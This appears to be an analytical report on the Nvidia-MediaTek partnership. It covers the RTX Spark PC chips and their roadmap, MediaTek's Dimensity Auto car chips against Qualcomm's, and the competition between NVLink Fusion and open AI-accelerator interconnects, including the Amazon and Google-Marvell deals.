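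Qualcomm has sold Arm chips for Windows PCs for longer, and its work with Microsoft on compatibility also helps RTX Spark. Its Snapdragon chips have less powerful graphics and compete more directly with the rumored N1 than with the N1X.

Intel could pose a more direct threat to MediaTek. Under the deal in which Nvidia invested in Intel, Intel is to make x86 PC chips that include Nvidia's RTX GPU chiplets. PC Gamer noted that this design closely resembles GB10, in which a MediaTek die sits beside an Nvidia GPU. Intel would do the job MediaTek does in RTX Spark, and buyers would avoid the problems of Windows on Arm. Nvidia would still earn money if buyers chose the Intel version, but MediaTek would not.

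### The roadmap to 2030

Jensen Huang announced two more generations of Spark chips at the June unveiling. Some reports date them to 2028 and 2030, while Heise (2026) gives a two-year period for each.

| Generation | Planned date | CPU cores | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace Blackwell (the current RTX Spark) | On sale since 2026 | Arm Cortex | LPDDR5X |
| Vera Rubin Spark | 2027–2028 | Nvidia's Olympus | LPDDR6 |
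| Rosa Feynman Spark | 2029–2030 | Probably Rigel, the core in Nvidia's Rosa server CPU | Not announced |

Nvidia also plans to include a smaller chip in each generation, according to HWCooling. LPDDR6 should raise memory bandwidth, the main limit on how fast AI models generate text, but Nvidia has not given a figure.

Tom's Hardware sees the long roadmap as a way to win the trust of PC makers and software companies, which have to invest in a new platform before it has many users. But PC Gamer warns that work on games and emulation for the first RTX Spark might not carry over when the CPU changes to Vera. Programs built for Arm should still run, since both CPUs use Arm's instruction set, but developers may have to tune them again.

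### Will Nvidia design later chips alone?

In June, Nvidia credited MediaTek with helping on the first RTX Spark but did not say who would work on its successors. In the August announcement, the companies said they would continue to collaborate on "multiple generations" of RTX Spark and DGX Spark chips that combine Nvidia GPUs with MediaTek SoCs.

ServeTheHome takes this to mean that Nvidia won't develop later Spark chips by itself, and that MediaTek will help with both Vera Rubin Spark and Rosa Feynman Spark. The first inference is reasonable for at least one more generation. The second is less certain, because Nvidia and MediaTek named neither chip and "multiple" could mean only two generations, including the current one. They also did not say that Nvidia would work only with MediaTek.

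Nvidia's switch to its own CPU cores mainly replaces Arm's work, rather than MediaTek's. MediaTek now lays out the CPU die and provides the memory controller, the USB and storage connections and the power management. That work will still be needed, and the companies' reference to "MediaTek SoCs" suggests that MediaTek will keep doing it. Nvidia could instead supply a finished CPU chiplet and leave MediaTek a smaller share of the chip.

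Nvidia could probably design these chips without MediaTek. It already sells DGX Station, a much larger desktop machine with a 72-core version of its Grace server CPU. But that machine needs far more power than a laptop can supply, and MediaTek is most experienced in low-power design. Nvidia also has more profitable work for its own engineers, since data center products bring in nearly all of its revenue.

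The two companies could also divide the chips in each generation between them. If Nvidia designed the next large Spark chip itself and MediaTek worked only on the smaller one, the companies would still be collaborating on multiple generations. MediaTek would then depend on sales of cheaper PCs, where it would compete with Qualcomm and perhaps soon with Intel's chips with Nvidia graphics.

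## The automotive chips

More than two years before GB10 went on sale, MediaTek and Nvidia announced a similar design for cars, with a MediaTek SoC beside an Nvidia GPU. That plan led to the current Dimensity Auto chips, which run a car's screens, voice assistant and entertainment. Nvidia also sells DRIVE AGX, a separate computer for driver assistance and self-driving, which carmakers can put in the same car as a Dimensity Auto chip.

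### The cockpit computer and the driving computer

A modern car contains dozens of small processors, but two computers handle most of the demanding computation. The cockpit computer draws the instruments and maps, plays music and answers spoken requests. The driving computer combines data from cameras, radar and other sensors to locate the road and other vehicles. When driver assistance is on, it also calculates how the car should steer and brake.

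| | Cockpit computer | Driving computer |
|---|---|---|
| Main jobs | Screens, voice assistant, navigation, games, phone and internet connections | Sensor processing, lane keeping, automatic braking, self-driving |
| Chip in the partnership | MediaTek's Dimensity Auto, with Nvidia graphics | Nvidia's DRIVE AGX |
| Possible result of a failure | The driver loses the map or the speedometer | The car steers or brakes wrongly |

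The cockpit computer has a lot in common with a phone, so it suits MediaTek. It needs good graphics, wireless connections and low power use, and it often runs Android apps. The driving computer needs far more AI processing and must always respond on time.

### From the 2023 plan to the C-X1

MediaTek (2023) announced the partnership on May 29, 2023, and Rick Tsai and Jensen Huang presented it together at Computex. MediaTek planned to build car SoCs with an Nvidia GPU chiplet, connected by a fast, coherent link. The chips would run Nvidia's software, including CUDA and its car operating system, DRIVE OS, and carmakers could pair them with Nvidia's driver-assistance products.

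The first four chips followed in March 2024. According to Telematics Wire's *MediaTek unveils Dimensity auto chipsets powered by NVIDIA* (2024), they ranged from the C-X1 for premium cars to the C-V1 for entry-level ones, and all four supported DRIVE OS. A carmaker could therefore reuse much of its software across cheap and expensive models. MediaTek's later announcements are mostly about the C-X1.

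It is unclear whether MediaTek kept the chiplet design. Tom's Hardware's *MediaTek rolls out first processors with built-in Nvidia graphics* reported that MediaTek had licensed Nvidia's GPU design, which Nvidia had offered for licensing since 2013 without announcing a licensee. MediaTek now says only that the C-X1 "integrates" an Nvidia GPU, which could mean a separate chiplet or a licensed design on MediaTek's own die.

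MediaTek gave most of the C-X1's specifications at the Shanghai auto show in April 2025 (MediaTek, 2025) and added performance figures at the Beijing show a year later (MediaTek, 2026).

| Feature | C-X1 |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 3-nanometer |
| CPU | Arm cores with the v9.2-A architecture |
| GPU | Nvidia Blackwell |
| AI performance | Up to 400 trillion operations per second |
| Game graphics | Up to 4K resolution at 60 frames per second |
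| Software | Nvidia DriveOS (the newer spelling of DRIVE OS) and CUDA |

Nvidia lists the same AI performance for the N1, the smaller of its two PC chips with MediaTek. This may mean the two GPUs are about the same size, but the match could be a coincidence because MediaTek does not say which number format its figure uses.

MediaTek wants carmakers to run language models on the chip itself, so that the voice assistant responds quickly and works without a connection. Memory is a difficulty, as it is on PCs. A model with 8 billion four-bit parameters takes up 4 gigabytes, so generating 20 tokens per second would normally require reading 80 gigabytes per second from memory that the car's screens also use. MediaTek says its decoding methods cut a large model's bandwidth needs to 10%, which would be 8 gigabytes per second in this case. To achieve that, the chip would have to produce about ten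 tokens each time it reads the model. Methods that draft several tokens at once usually produce fewer, so the 10% figure is probably a best case.

The chip can also run several models on the GPU at the same time, which MediaTek says raises throughput by up to 50%. This would help when one model processes the driver's speech while another monitors for signs of drowsiness.

### Customers and production dates

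Foxtron, the electric vehicle subsidiary of the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn, appears to be the only C-X1 customer that MediaTek has named. MediaTek (2026) said in June that Foxtron would put the chip into "premium automotive solutions", but did not name a model or a date. Foxtron designs and builds vehicles for other companies, so the first cars with the chip might be sold under another brand.

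Expectations were higher in July 2025, when Liu and Kuo described the chip in *MediaTek's C-X1 takes market by storm to fuel 2026 revenue* as gaining traction and soon to bring in money. But Peddie (2026) writes in *MediaTek's AI bets diverge across markets* that car programs take three to five years to produce revenue. In April 2025 MediaTek said the C-X1 was ready for carmakers to integrate, so a program that began then would produce revenue in 2028 at the earliest. On the same schedule, Foxtron's cars would arrive in 2029 or later. Some carmakers, particularly in China, work faster.

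MediaTek was still approving parts to go with the chip in the summer of 2026. One of them is an Infineon memory chip that stores the code a cockpit computer needs to start up. AutoTechInsight's *MediaTek qualifies Infineon 512-Mb Quad SPI NOR Flash* describes it as an option for future systems.

In *Does FOXTRON's Adoption of Dimensity AX C-X1 Validate MediaTek's Automotive Ambitions?*, Blanchard (2026) calls MediaTek a relatively late entrant that had seemed to struggle to get its chips into vehicles. He sees the Foxtron agreement as progress and thinks Nvidia's name helps MediaTek gain access to customers. His employer, Futurum, advises technology companies it writes about, but his view of Nvidia's role is plausible because carmakers commit to a chip for many years and a well-known partner makes a newcomer look less risky.

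### How the two chips work side by side

In a car with both chips, the C-X1 runs the cockpit and DRIVE AGX handles the driving. In 2025, MediaTek named Thor, a version of DRIVE AGX, as a suitable partner for the C-X1 and said the two could run every function in the vehicle. Because both chips run DriveOS, a carmaker can share computing resources between them and choose which chip runs some applications. A parked car could, in principle, use the idle driving computer to run a larger language model than the C-X1 could run alone.

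Safety rules limit how far this can go. Carmakers follow ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of a car's electronics. Engineers grade each possible failure by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and whether the driver could still prevent the harm. The grades, called automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), run from A to D, the strictest. Steering and braking usually need ASIL D, while playing music needs no grade.

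When software with different grades shares a chip, engineers must show that the less critical programs can't disturb the more critical ones, for example by overwriting their memory or using up their processor time. Otherwise, they have to develop all the software on the chip to the strictest grade that any of it needs, which would be impossible for games from an app store.

Separate chips make the problem easier, since a game that crashes the cockpit chip can't take memory or processor time from the driving chip. Engineers still have to check the connection between the two and make sure the driving chip never relies on a cockpit function with a lower safety grade. A carmaker could move a navigation app from one chip to the other fairly freely, but it couldn't move automatic braking to the C-X1 without certifying that chip for the job.

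The cockpit chip has a smaller version of the same problem, because the speedometer and warning lights must keep working when an app fails. The C-X1 handles this with virtualization, which divides one chip into several virtual computers, each with its own operating system. MediaTek's *Dimensity Auto Cockpit Platform C-X1* says the hardware supports this separation and "automotive-grade safety standards", but does not state an ASIL grade.

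### What the August 2026 announcement adds

Nvidia and MediaTek promised to keep working together on cars "across future generations", but they named no new product, customer or date. Their other statements about cars described existing technology, such as Dimensity Auto's ability to "work alongside" DRIVE AGX. Carmakers had heard about that pairing in 2023 and 2025.

The most likely next product is a 2-nanometer cockpit chip, which MediaTek said in April it would launch "in the near future". The company did not say whether the chip would include an Nvidia GPU. The August promise makes that more likely, but MediaTek also designs its own AI processors and could use those instead, as it did in a chip for the Japanese car-parts maker Denso.

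### The stalled Denso chip

MediaTek and Denso announced their project in December 2025. Their chip handles both driver assistance and the cockpit, so it would compete with the combination of C-X1 and DRIVE AGX. MediaTek contributed the CPU, AI processor and camera-image processor, and Denso contributed its experience in safety and vehicle systems.

Putting both jobs on one chip requires designing for safety. Semicon Leaders Asia's *MediaTek and DENSO Join Forces to Develop Advanced Automotive SoC Platform* gives the chip's safety targets as ASIL B and D. Peddie lists lockstep cores, which run the same instructions in parallel so that the chip can detect an error when their results differ. The chip also has a "safety island", a protected area that typically monitors the rest of the chip and can respond to failures.

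On December 3, 2026, *Nikkei Asia* reported that the project had stalled because Toyota, the expected main customer, was holding back. Kothari's *Toyota Could Walk Away From A Self-Driving Chip* relays that the partners had spent hundreds of millions of dollars and that the 3-nanometer chip had been on track for mass production at TSMC. Toyota has not made a final decision and is still working out how to compete with Tesla and Chinese carmakers. It plans to introduce a more capable driver-assistance system of its own in 2028.

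Peddie thinks the setback pushes MediaTek's driver-assistance revenue toward the end of the decade. On his three-to-five-year schedule, a program that a carmaker started with the chip in early 2027 would produce revenue in 2030 at the earliest. He also points out that MediaTek can offer the technology to other customers.

The delay could bring MediaTek closer to Nvidia. Without the Denso chip, MediaTek has less of its own to offer a carmaker that wants driver assistance, so it has more reason to recommend Nvidia's DRIVE AGX alongside the C-X1.

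### Qualcomm's single chip

Qualcomm, MediaTek's main rival in phones, sells a chip that can run both the cockpit and driver assistance. Telematics Wire's *ECARX's game-changing Zenith platform* (2026), a press release from the car-computer supplier ECARX, describes a system that does this with a single Qualcomm SA8797. ECARX showed a pre-production sample of the system in January 2026.

The D19, from the Chinese carmaker Leapmotor, entered production around the same time. Qualcomm (2026) says its central computer uses two SA8797P chips and runs the cockpit, driver assistance, door and climate controls, and the gateway that connects the car's internal networks. The computer supports up to eight displays and 13 cameras. The driver assistance is Level 2, meaning the driver must supervise at all times.

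The D19 therefore has as many main chips as a car with a C-X1 and DRIVE AGX, but its two chips are the same model from one supplier. That should simplify purchasing and software development. The Nvidia and MediaTek combination lets a carmaker choose a chip designed for each job and upgrade the driving computer without replacing the cockpit computer. It can also leave DRIVE AGX out of a cheaper car and keep the same cockpit software.

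A true single-chip system is cheaper for ordinary cars. Two different chips normally need separate memory, which is expensive during the current shortage, and more space and cooling. However, the single chip has to be powerful enough to run the cockpit and driving software when both are at their busiest, and its engineers have to prove that the cockpit software can't interfere with the driving software. Two chips make more sense as a car takes over more of the driving, because both the computing load and the safety requirements rise.

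TechInsights (2026) saw a rapid shift toward central computers that do many jobs at the CES trade show that January, and warned that carmakers could become locked into one platform. That risk applies to both approaches. A carmaker could pair the C-X1 with another company's driving chip but would lose the resource sharing that depends on DriveOS.

### The size of each company's car business

Qualcomm's automotive revenue was $1.99 billion in the quarter to September 27, 2026, up 89% from a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *高通第四季度营收同比下降8%，汽车业务营收增89%首破20亿美元* (2026). For the full fiscal year it was $6.0 billion, up 52%. Car chips now bring in almost a fifth of Qualcomm's revenue, and in the latest quarter their growth offset about half of the fall in its phone revenue.

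This puts Qualcomm third among car-chip makers, behind Infineon at $2.36 billion and NXP at $2.07 billion, according to the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. Infineon and NXP mostly sell other kinds of chips, such as power switches and small controllers. The site also reports that BMW agreed in July to buy Qualcomm's cockpit and driver-assistance chips for the next ten years. Neither company disclosed the deal's value.

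MediaTek doesn't report car chips separately. Smart Edge Platforms, the division that includes them, had revenue of about $3 billion in the third quarter. Qualcomm's car business alone is about two-thirds as large. Nvidia includes its car chips in the $8.2 billion it earned outside data centers last quarter, along with its graphics cards for games.

Blanchard cites a Futurum forecast that the car-chip market will grow from $41.9 billion in 2025 to $56.6 billion in 2030, or about 6% a year. MediaTek would have to take business from established suppliers to grow much faster than that, as Qualcomm has probably done. Even a car business as large as Qualcomm's would bring MediaTek less than half of the $16 billion it expects from its first AI accelerator in 2027.

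## The competition to connect custom AI chips

The accelerator behind that $16 billion forecast is probably a Google TPU, which uses Google's own inter-chip interconnect (ICI) instead of NVLink. Other XPU designers can choose NVLink Fusion, UALink (an open standard), or one of several Ethernet-based networks. MediaTek's agreement with Nvidia will bring in little data center business if customers prefer the alternatives.

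### The main networks

UALink (Ultra Accelerator Link) comes from a consortium of more than 115 companies, according to Converge Digest. The consortium publishes specifications that any company can use to build compatible accelerators and switches. Broadcom, which designs custom chips and makes network switches, wrote a rival specification called Scale-Up Ethernet (SUE). APNIC's *Scale up fabrics* (2025) reports that Broadcom wanted to make SUE a standard through the Open Compute Project. ESUN (Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking), a group within the same project, works on common rules for this kind of Ethernet. Nvidia joined ESUN at its launch in October 2025, along with AMD, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

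The bandwidth figures in the table count both directions.

| Network | Owner | Who can build compatible parts | Bandwidth per accelerator | Largest domain | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink Fusion | Nvidia | Only companies that Nvidia approves | 3 to 3.6 TB/s | 72; up to 1,152 planned | Nvidia ships the network with its own GPUs, but no named XPU customer has announced a shipping product |
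| UALink | Consortium | Anyone | 0.05 TB/s for each lane | 1,024 | The consortium expects products in 2027 |
| SUE | Broadcom | Anyone | 0.2 TB/s for each 800-gigabit port | At least 1,024, according to Broadcom | Broadcom sells switch chips for it |
| ESUN | Open Compute Project members | Anyone | Not fixed | Not fixed | A set of shared rules, not a product |
| ICI | Google | Google and its suppliers | 1.2 TB/s | 9,216 | Google uses it in its TPU systems |

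*UALink Consortium Releases Ultra Accelerator Link 200G 1.0 Spec* (insideHPC, 2025) gives UALink's speed as 200 gigabits per second per lane in each direction. An accelerator would need 72 lanes to match the 3.6 terabytes per second that Nvidia's current GPUs get from NVLink. Nvidia now gives a figure of 3 terabytes per second for XPUs and doesn't explain the difference. The chiplet may have fewer links, or Nvidia may have subtracted some overhead.

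The domain sizes are harder to compare. Google has built systems with 9,216 Ironwood TPUs, which it introduced in 2025. UALink's 1,024 is the limit in the specification, and Nvidia's 1,152 is a plan for 2028.

### Sharing memory

UALink is a load/store network like NVLink, and SUE can carry load/store requests inside Ethernet packets. All three can therefore connect chips closely enough for a scale-up network.

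IEEE ComSoc argues that UALink and SUE still lack two of NVLink's advantages, memory coherency and direct connections between accelerators. The second point is misleading, because data in Nvidia's NVL72 racks also goes through a switch. Coherency is a more serious difference, because without it software has to keep chips from using outdated data, for example by making every chip finish writing before any starts to read.

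That is probably a small disadvantage for most AI work. Programs that train or run large models usually exchange data at planned points, so their developers already know when each chip must wait. Coherency helps more when a CPU and an accelerator work on the same data at unpredictable times, and Nvidia has a separate link, NVLink-C2C, for those cases.

### Making Ethernet fast enough

Ordinary Ethernet works well for large transfers between distant machines, but it is less suited to the constant small requests inside a rack, partly because a busy switch can drop a packet and the sender detects the loss only after a delay.

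Conference slides from Broadcom (2026) list several changes that address this. Credit-based flow control makes a sender wait until the device at the other end of the cable has room for more data. Link-layer retry resends a damaged packet over the cable where the damage occurred, so the first chip doesn't have to start the request again. A shorter error-correcting code reduces the delay at each link.

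Packet headers, which carry addresses and other information, are another source of waste. When Broadcom introduced its Tomahawk Ultra switch chip in July 2025, it said the chip could work with headers as small as 10 bytes instead of 46. If an XPU sends 128 bytes of data, the data makes up 74% of the packet with the long header and 93% with the short one. With 4,096 bytes of data, it makes up about 99% or more either way, so shorter headers mostly benefit small requests.

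Tomahawk Ultra can handle 51.2 terabits per second, enough for 64 ports at 800 gigabits per second each. Eighteen of these chips could connect 64 accelerators if each accelerator had a link to every chip. Each accelerator could then send 1.8 terabytes per second, as much as a GPU with sixth-generation NVLink. The accelerator's designer would have to fit 18 Ethernet ports of that speed, but the switches are already on sale.

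Broadcom says its Tomahawk Ultra switch has a latency of 250 nanoseconds. That can't be compared directly with Nvidia's latency claim for NVLink Fusion, because Broadcom's figure covers only the switch and Nvidia doesn't say whether it compared NVLink with Ethernet equipment made for scale-up networks. It's also unclear whether Nvidia used such equipment as the baseline for its claim that NVLink Fusion handles ten times as many packets per second.

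Broadcom's slides place the Ethernet design ESUN in the layer that forwards packets, and SUE in the transport layer above it, which manages the exchange between two chips. UALink over Ethernet and a protocol from Meta are other options for the transport layer. A hyperscaler could therefore change the transport protocol in its next XPU and perhaps keep the same switches, which it can't do with NVLink.

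### Google's grid

Google's grid in Ironwood systems has three dimensions, so each TPU is linked to six neighbors. Data for a distant chip passes through the chips in between. If Google arranged 9,216 TPUs in a grid of 16 by 24 by 24, the average route would have 16 links and the longest 32.

A ring all-reduce suits this grid because each chip sends data only to a neighbor. The grid is less suited to models with many experts, where any chip may need to send data to any other and long routes take bandwidth from other traffic. An NVL72 rack handles that pattern better because it has only one switch between any two accelerators and gives each accelerator three times Ironwood's bandwidth. But Google's network connects 128 times as many chips, and Google's software plans traffic to suit the grid.

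### Marvell drops native UALink switches

UALink suffered a setback in December 2026, when Marvell abandoned switches made specifically for it, according to *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* (Shilov, 2026) in Tom's Hardware. Marvell will instead work on UALink over Ethernet and other Ethernet designs. Its chief executive said on an earnings call that "Ethernet always wins," quoting a saying from the networking business.

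A year earlier, Marvell had been preparing two large switches for UALink and ESUN. Zacks reported that Marvell planned to send out samples in its 2027 fiscal year and reach volume production in 2028. Marvell had also offered to build UALink controllers into customers' accelerators.

UALink can work without native switches. AMD's Helios racks, Nvidia's most direct competition in complete AI systems, run the protocol over Ethernet switches, according to SemiAnalysis' *UALink*. But companies that hoped to buy native equipment were already waiting for it, and they now have one fewer large supplier. *UALink 2.0 Targets NVIDIA's Grip on AI Interconnects* described the effort as "largely theoretical" and expected commercial products in 2027. When the consortium released version 2.0, it was still planning programs to test whether different companies' parts work together, according to StorageNewsletter.

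MediaTek supports UALink as well as NVLink, so this weakens one of its options. A customer that starts designing an XPU now and wants to avoid Nvidia will probably look first at Ethernet.

Smaller companies are also entering the market. *Cornelis Mounts Scale-Up Challenge To Nvidia, Teases Potential Qualcomm Tie-Up* (Martin, 2026) reports that Cornelis Networks raised $205 million and plans an open alternative to NVLink, possibly with Qualcomm's support. Nvidia has invested in a startup called Upscale. *Nvidia-backed Upscale takes on AI networking silos with Token Fabric* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Upscale combines its own scale-up chip with Nvidia's Ethernet equipment for the wider data center. Nvidia could therefore benefit from Upscale's sales even when a customer doesn't choose NVLink.

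### Who has adopted NVLink Fusion

Nvidia listed 16 NVLink Fusion partners in September 2026, most of which don't plan to buy it for their own accelerators. Alchip, GUC, Marvell and MediaTek design chips for other companies, Cadence and Synopsys sell design tools, and Astera Labs, Ayar Labs and Lightmatter make parts for connections. Arm, Intel, Fujitsu and SiFive are listed mainly for their CPUs. Amazon and d-Matrix appear to be the only partners that have named an accelerator for use with NVLink Fusion.

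d-Matrix, a startup that makes chips for running AI models, joined in September. It will use NVLink Fusion to connect the next generation of its Raptor XPUs. It also plans to buy Nvidia's Vera CPUs, network cards, data-processing units and Ethernet switches, so Nvidia would supply most of the important chips in the system apart from the XPU. Sid Sheth, its chief executive, said the arrangement gives customers "a faster, lower-risk path" to using its chips. Nvidia's announcement gives no shipping date or number of chips.

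The announcement also suggests that XPUs and GPUs may not be able to share an NVLink domain. d-Matrix plans to connect its XPUs in one domain and run its racks "alongside" Nvidia's GPU racks, which seem to be in a separate domain. Each set of racks would do part of the work of answering a user.

Marvell offers the technology to other companies. Its March agreement with Nvidia covers networking that works with NVLink Fusion, but Marvell did not say it could make its own NVLink switches. Like MediaTek, Marvell has not named a customer that will use NVLink Fusion through it.

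### Amazon's agreement

Amazon is the most important adopter because it already builds its own XPU, Trainium, in large numbers. In December 2025 it announced that the next generation would support NVLink Fusion. Nvidia identified that chip as Trainium4 and said Amazon would use NVLink Fusion with its own Graviton CPUs and network adapters. Nvidia would therefore supply less of the equipment around each Trainium chip than around each d-Matrix chip.

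Amazon and Nvidia expanded their partnership in August 2026. Amazon plans to deploy 2 million additional Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, on top of the more than 1 million it already planned to add starting in 2026. The additional 2 million would fill almost 28,000 racks of 72 GPUs, though Amazon may not use such racks for all of them. Amazon will also offer Nvidia's Vera CPUs to its cloud customers, and the two companies plan to build data centers with 100,000 GPUs for the US government.

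The same announcement covers NVHBM, Nvidia's custom memory. Amazon says its chip design group, Annapurna Labs, will "work with" the technology, which "would give" Trainium faster and more efficient memory. Amazon's wording here is less definite than its wording on GPUs. StorageReview quotes Nafea Bshara of Annapurna Labs as looking forward to benefits for "future AWS infrastructure designs", which could mean a chip after Trainium4.

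Amazon describes Trainium4's integration with NVLink Fusion as a feature of a coming generation, although IEEE ComSoc writes that Amazon has already completed it. Amazon also mentions cloud machines "including those using NVLink Fusion" in a list of what customers can use today, but it doesn't name any such machine, so this may refer to future products.

Amazon has not said how many Trainium4 chips will use NVLink, and it has kept other options open. It helped set up the UALink consortium in 2024. In December 2025, it received a warrant to buy up to 1,045,171 Marvell shares, according to a Marvell filing on FinancialReports. The warrant vests as Amazon buys optical connection products that Marvell acquired with the startup Celestial AI, and the purchases can continue until the end of 2030.

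Still, Amazon's decision is the best evidence that a company experienced in custom AI chips may want NVLink. Earlier Trainium chips used Amazon's own scale-up network, so Amazon could have continued without Nvidia.

### Broadcom, Marvell and Alchip

The agreement with Nvidia lets MediaTek offer NVLink to its customers, but not exclusively. Marvell and Alchip have been in the NVLink Fusion program since it launched in 2025, and GUC is also a partner. A customer that wants NVLink can ask all four for a price. MediaTek's advantages are the $3.9 billion it has raised to secure scarce parts and its experience designing GB10 with Nvidia.

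Alchip may find it harder to compete on supply, since it is much smaller. But it can also offer Nvidia's chiplet and rack design. Nvidia has a reason to keep several design partners in business, because more partners mean more XPUs that could use its switches.

Broadcom is the largest company missing from Nvidia's list. It sells both custom chips and the Ethernet switches that can connect them, so it would lose some business if a customer chose NVLink Fusion, even if it still designed that customer's XPU. Investing.com, as cited by TrendForce, says the MediaTek deal raises the standard for integration and speed but leaves Broadcom and Marvell as "formidable players". That seems right for Broadcom at least. Its agreement to design and supply Google's TPUs runs through 2031, according to Futurum's *Marvell Attaches Across Google's TPU Stack With a Warrant Vesting Toward $120B*, and those chips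 won't use NVLink.

Marvell has customers on both sides. Futurum, a research firm that also advises technology companies, believes Marvell is the only independent chip designer with signed programs at Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Marvell has disclosed 18 custom chip projects, 12 of them for the four largest American hyperscalers. Only three of those 12 are XPUs, and the rest are supporting chips, such as memory and storage controllers.

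Marvell aims for more than $10 billion in custom chip revenue in its 2029 fiscal year, which falls mostly in calendar 2028. MediaTek expects about $16 billion from a single accelerator in 2027. On these forecasts, MediaTek will overtake Marvell in custom chip revenue even without NVLink Fusion.

### Google's agreement with Marvell

Google added Marvell to its TPU suppliers a month before the MediaTek deal. The two companies signed an agreement on July 29, 2026, according to Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator. The agreement covers custom chips that "attach to the TPU ecosystem", including accelerators for running AI models, controllers for storage, memory and networks, and computing circuits placed close to memory.

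On August 18, Marvell gave Google a warrant to buy 58,970,907 shares, about 7% of the company, at $206.58 each. Google paid nothing for the warrant, but buying all the shares would cost it about $12.2 billion.

Google has to earn nearly all of them by buying chips:

- 1,360,867 shares vest in equal quarterly parts over the first year, whatever Google buys.
- The other 57,610,040 vest in 240 equal parts, one for each $500 million of revenue that Marvell gets from the custom products. Purchases count from the third quarter of Marvell's 2027 fiscal year to the end of fiscal 2033.

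Google can use the warrant until August 18, 2033. It can't transfer the warrant outside its own group without Marvell's consent.

The warrant works like a discount that grows with Marvell's share price. Each of the 240 parts covers about 240,000 shares. Futurum calculates that at $230, roughly the price after the announcement, one part is worth $5.6 million to Google, or 1.1% of the $500 million it must spend to earn it. At $329.88, Marvell's highest price in June, it would be worth $29.6 million, or 5.9%. If the shares stay below $206.58, Google gets no discount.

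All 240 parts add up to a maximum of $120 billion of purchases, which Marvell's filing describes as "discretionary". Futurum notes that the filing discloses no minimum order and no promise that Google will use only Marvell. To reach $120 billion in six and a half years, Google would have to spend more than $18 billion a year, almost twice Marvell's target for all its custom chip customers in fiscal 2029. Futurum expects no meaningful revenue before fiscal 2028.

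Investors still liked the news. Marvell's shares rose 9.8%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Marvell shares jump 9.8% on Google chip design deal* (2026).

Most of the products on the list would sit beside a TPU, but the "AI inference accelerators" are a risk for MediaTek because they could take over work from TPUs, possibly including the one it helps to produce. Futurum thinks Marvell might instead work on Frozen v2, a reported Google project to build the structure of its Gemini AI model directly into a chip. Google plans to use fewer of those chips than TPUs, starting in 2028. In either case, Google now has Broadcom, MediaTek and Marvell competing for its orders and can move work among them with each chip generation.

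Marvell's deals also show how little these alliances restrict a design partner. Within five months, it took $2 billion from Nvidia to support NVLink and then agreed to build chips for Google's rival system. MediaTek's work for Google suggests that it has as much freedom as Marvell, although IEEE ComSoc argues that the bonds and NVLink Fusion "effectively bind" MediaTek to Nvidia.

### How Nvidia could gain from a lost GPU sale

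*Forbes*, as cited by TrendForce, argues that hyperscalers may replace Nvidia's GPUs with XPUs but keep its network and racks. If a customer has already decided to build an XPU, Nvidia still earns money if the customer uses NVLink Fusion, but not if it uses a rival's network.

d-Matrix is a good example. It sells its own accelerators, so Nvidia was never going to supply the main chip in its racks. Every CPU, network card and switch that d-Matrix buys is extra revenue. Nvidia also gets another company whose engineers and customers know its equipment.

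The argument is weaker if NVLink Fusion persuades a company to build an XPU that it would otherwise have found too difficult. Suppose, for illustration, that Nvidia makes a gross profit of $30,000 on a GPU and $3,000 on the equipment for one XPU. If a share f of the XPUs replaces GPUs that customers would have bought, one for one:

average gain per XPU = $3,000 − f × $30,000

Nvidia then gains overall only if fewer than one in ten XPUs replaces a GPU sale. If it earned $10,000 on each XPU, the limit would be one in three. The parts that save customers the most time are also the most likely to create new competitors to its GPUs, so Nvidia has a reason to charge a high price for them or to favor customers that have already committed to an XPU.

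Amazon fits the optimistic case so far. It designed several generations of Trainium before choosing NVLink Fusion, and it also plans to buy 2 million more GPUs. But strong demand for AI computing could explain the GPU order even without NVLink.

### Why hyperscalers might refuse

Hyperscalers that design XPUs to depend less on Nvidia may not want Nvidia's closed chiplet in every package. Patrizio adds that NVLink Fusion helps lock in customers because it is unlikely to connect to AMD's processors (*Nvidia invests $3.5B in MediaTek to extend its grip on AI*, 2026). Nvidia says the technology works with x86 CPUs, but its partner list includes Intel, not AMD.

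Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI are also missing from the list. All four are developing accelerators, and Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have joined ESUN, as has Nvidia. They could all still adopt NVLink Fusion later, as Amazon did despite its part in UALink. But Google, MediaTek's largest known AI customer, is very unlikely to give up its own network.

That leaves MediaTek with a smaller group of likely NVLink customers, those with enough money and demand to justify an XPU but no preferred scale-up network. They include AI developers building their first chip and chip startups like d-Matrix.

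Customers have reasons to prefer an open network, too. NAND Research's *UALink Consortium Releases UALink 1.0* lists more price competition, the freedom to mix accelerators from different makers and possibly cheaper switches. It also cites claims that UALink could save 150 to 200 watts per accelerator, or 11 to 14 kilowatts in a group of 72. Nvidia's figures for NVHBM imply a smaller saving of roughly 60 watts per XPU. But customers can't check the UALink claims until products arrive, and NVLink already works in thousands of racks.

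### What a customer could replace later

The time NVLink Fusion saves depends on what the customer has already built. Suppose a company plans to use 200,000 XPUs that each save it $5,000 a year compared with GPUs. That saves $1 billion a year, so getting the chips six months earlier is worth $500 million, or $2,500 per XPU. If Nvidia's network costs $1,500 more per XPU than Ethernet, the company still gains $1,000 on each.

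By the next generation, the company could have tested its own Ethernet network, and Nvidia's parts might save it no time. In that case, it would spend an extra $1,500 per XPU, or $300 million in total, for no benefit unless NVLink was also faster. Before it designs its first chip, a customer therefore has to consider how easily it could later switch away from NVLink.

Some parts are easy to replace. The customer can choose another company's scale-out cards and switches from the start, or change them when it adds racks. The building, power supply and cooling would remain useful with a different network. NAND Research thinks UALink switches might fit into existing rack designs, although the customer would need new switch trays and cables.

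Choosing a CPU is somewhat harder. A customer that connects it by PCIe can choose from many products, but one that uses NVLink-C2C needs a CPU that has Nvidia's link.

Replacing the chiplet or the memory requires a new XPU. Version 2.0 of UALink includes a chiplet specification that follows the UCIe standard, so a future UALink chiplet could use the same type of physical connection as Nvidia's, but the compute die would still need to support both protocols. NVHBM is harder to replace, because a compute die designed only for it has no controller for ordinary memory. A cautious customer could use Nvidia's network but keep standard HBM, giving up some performance to have one less part to redesign.

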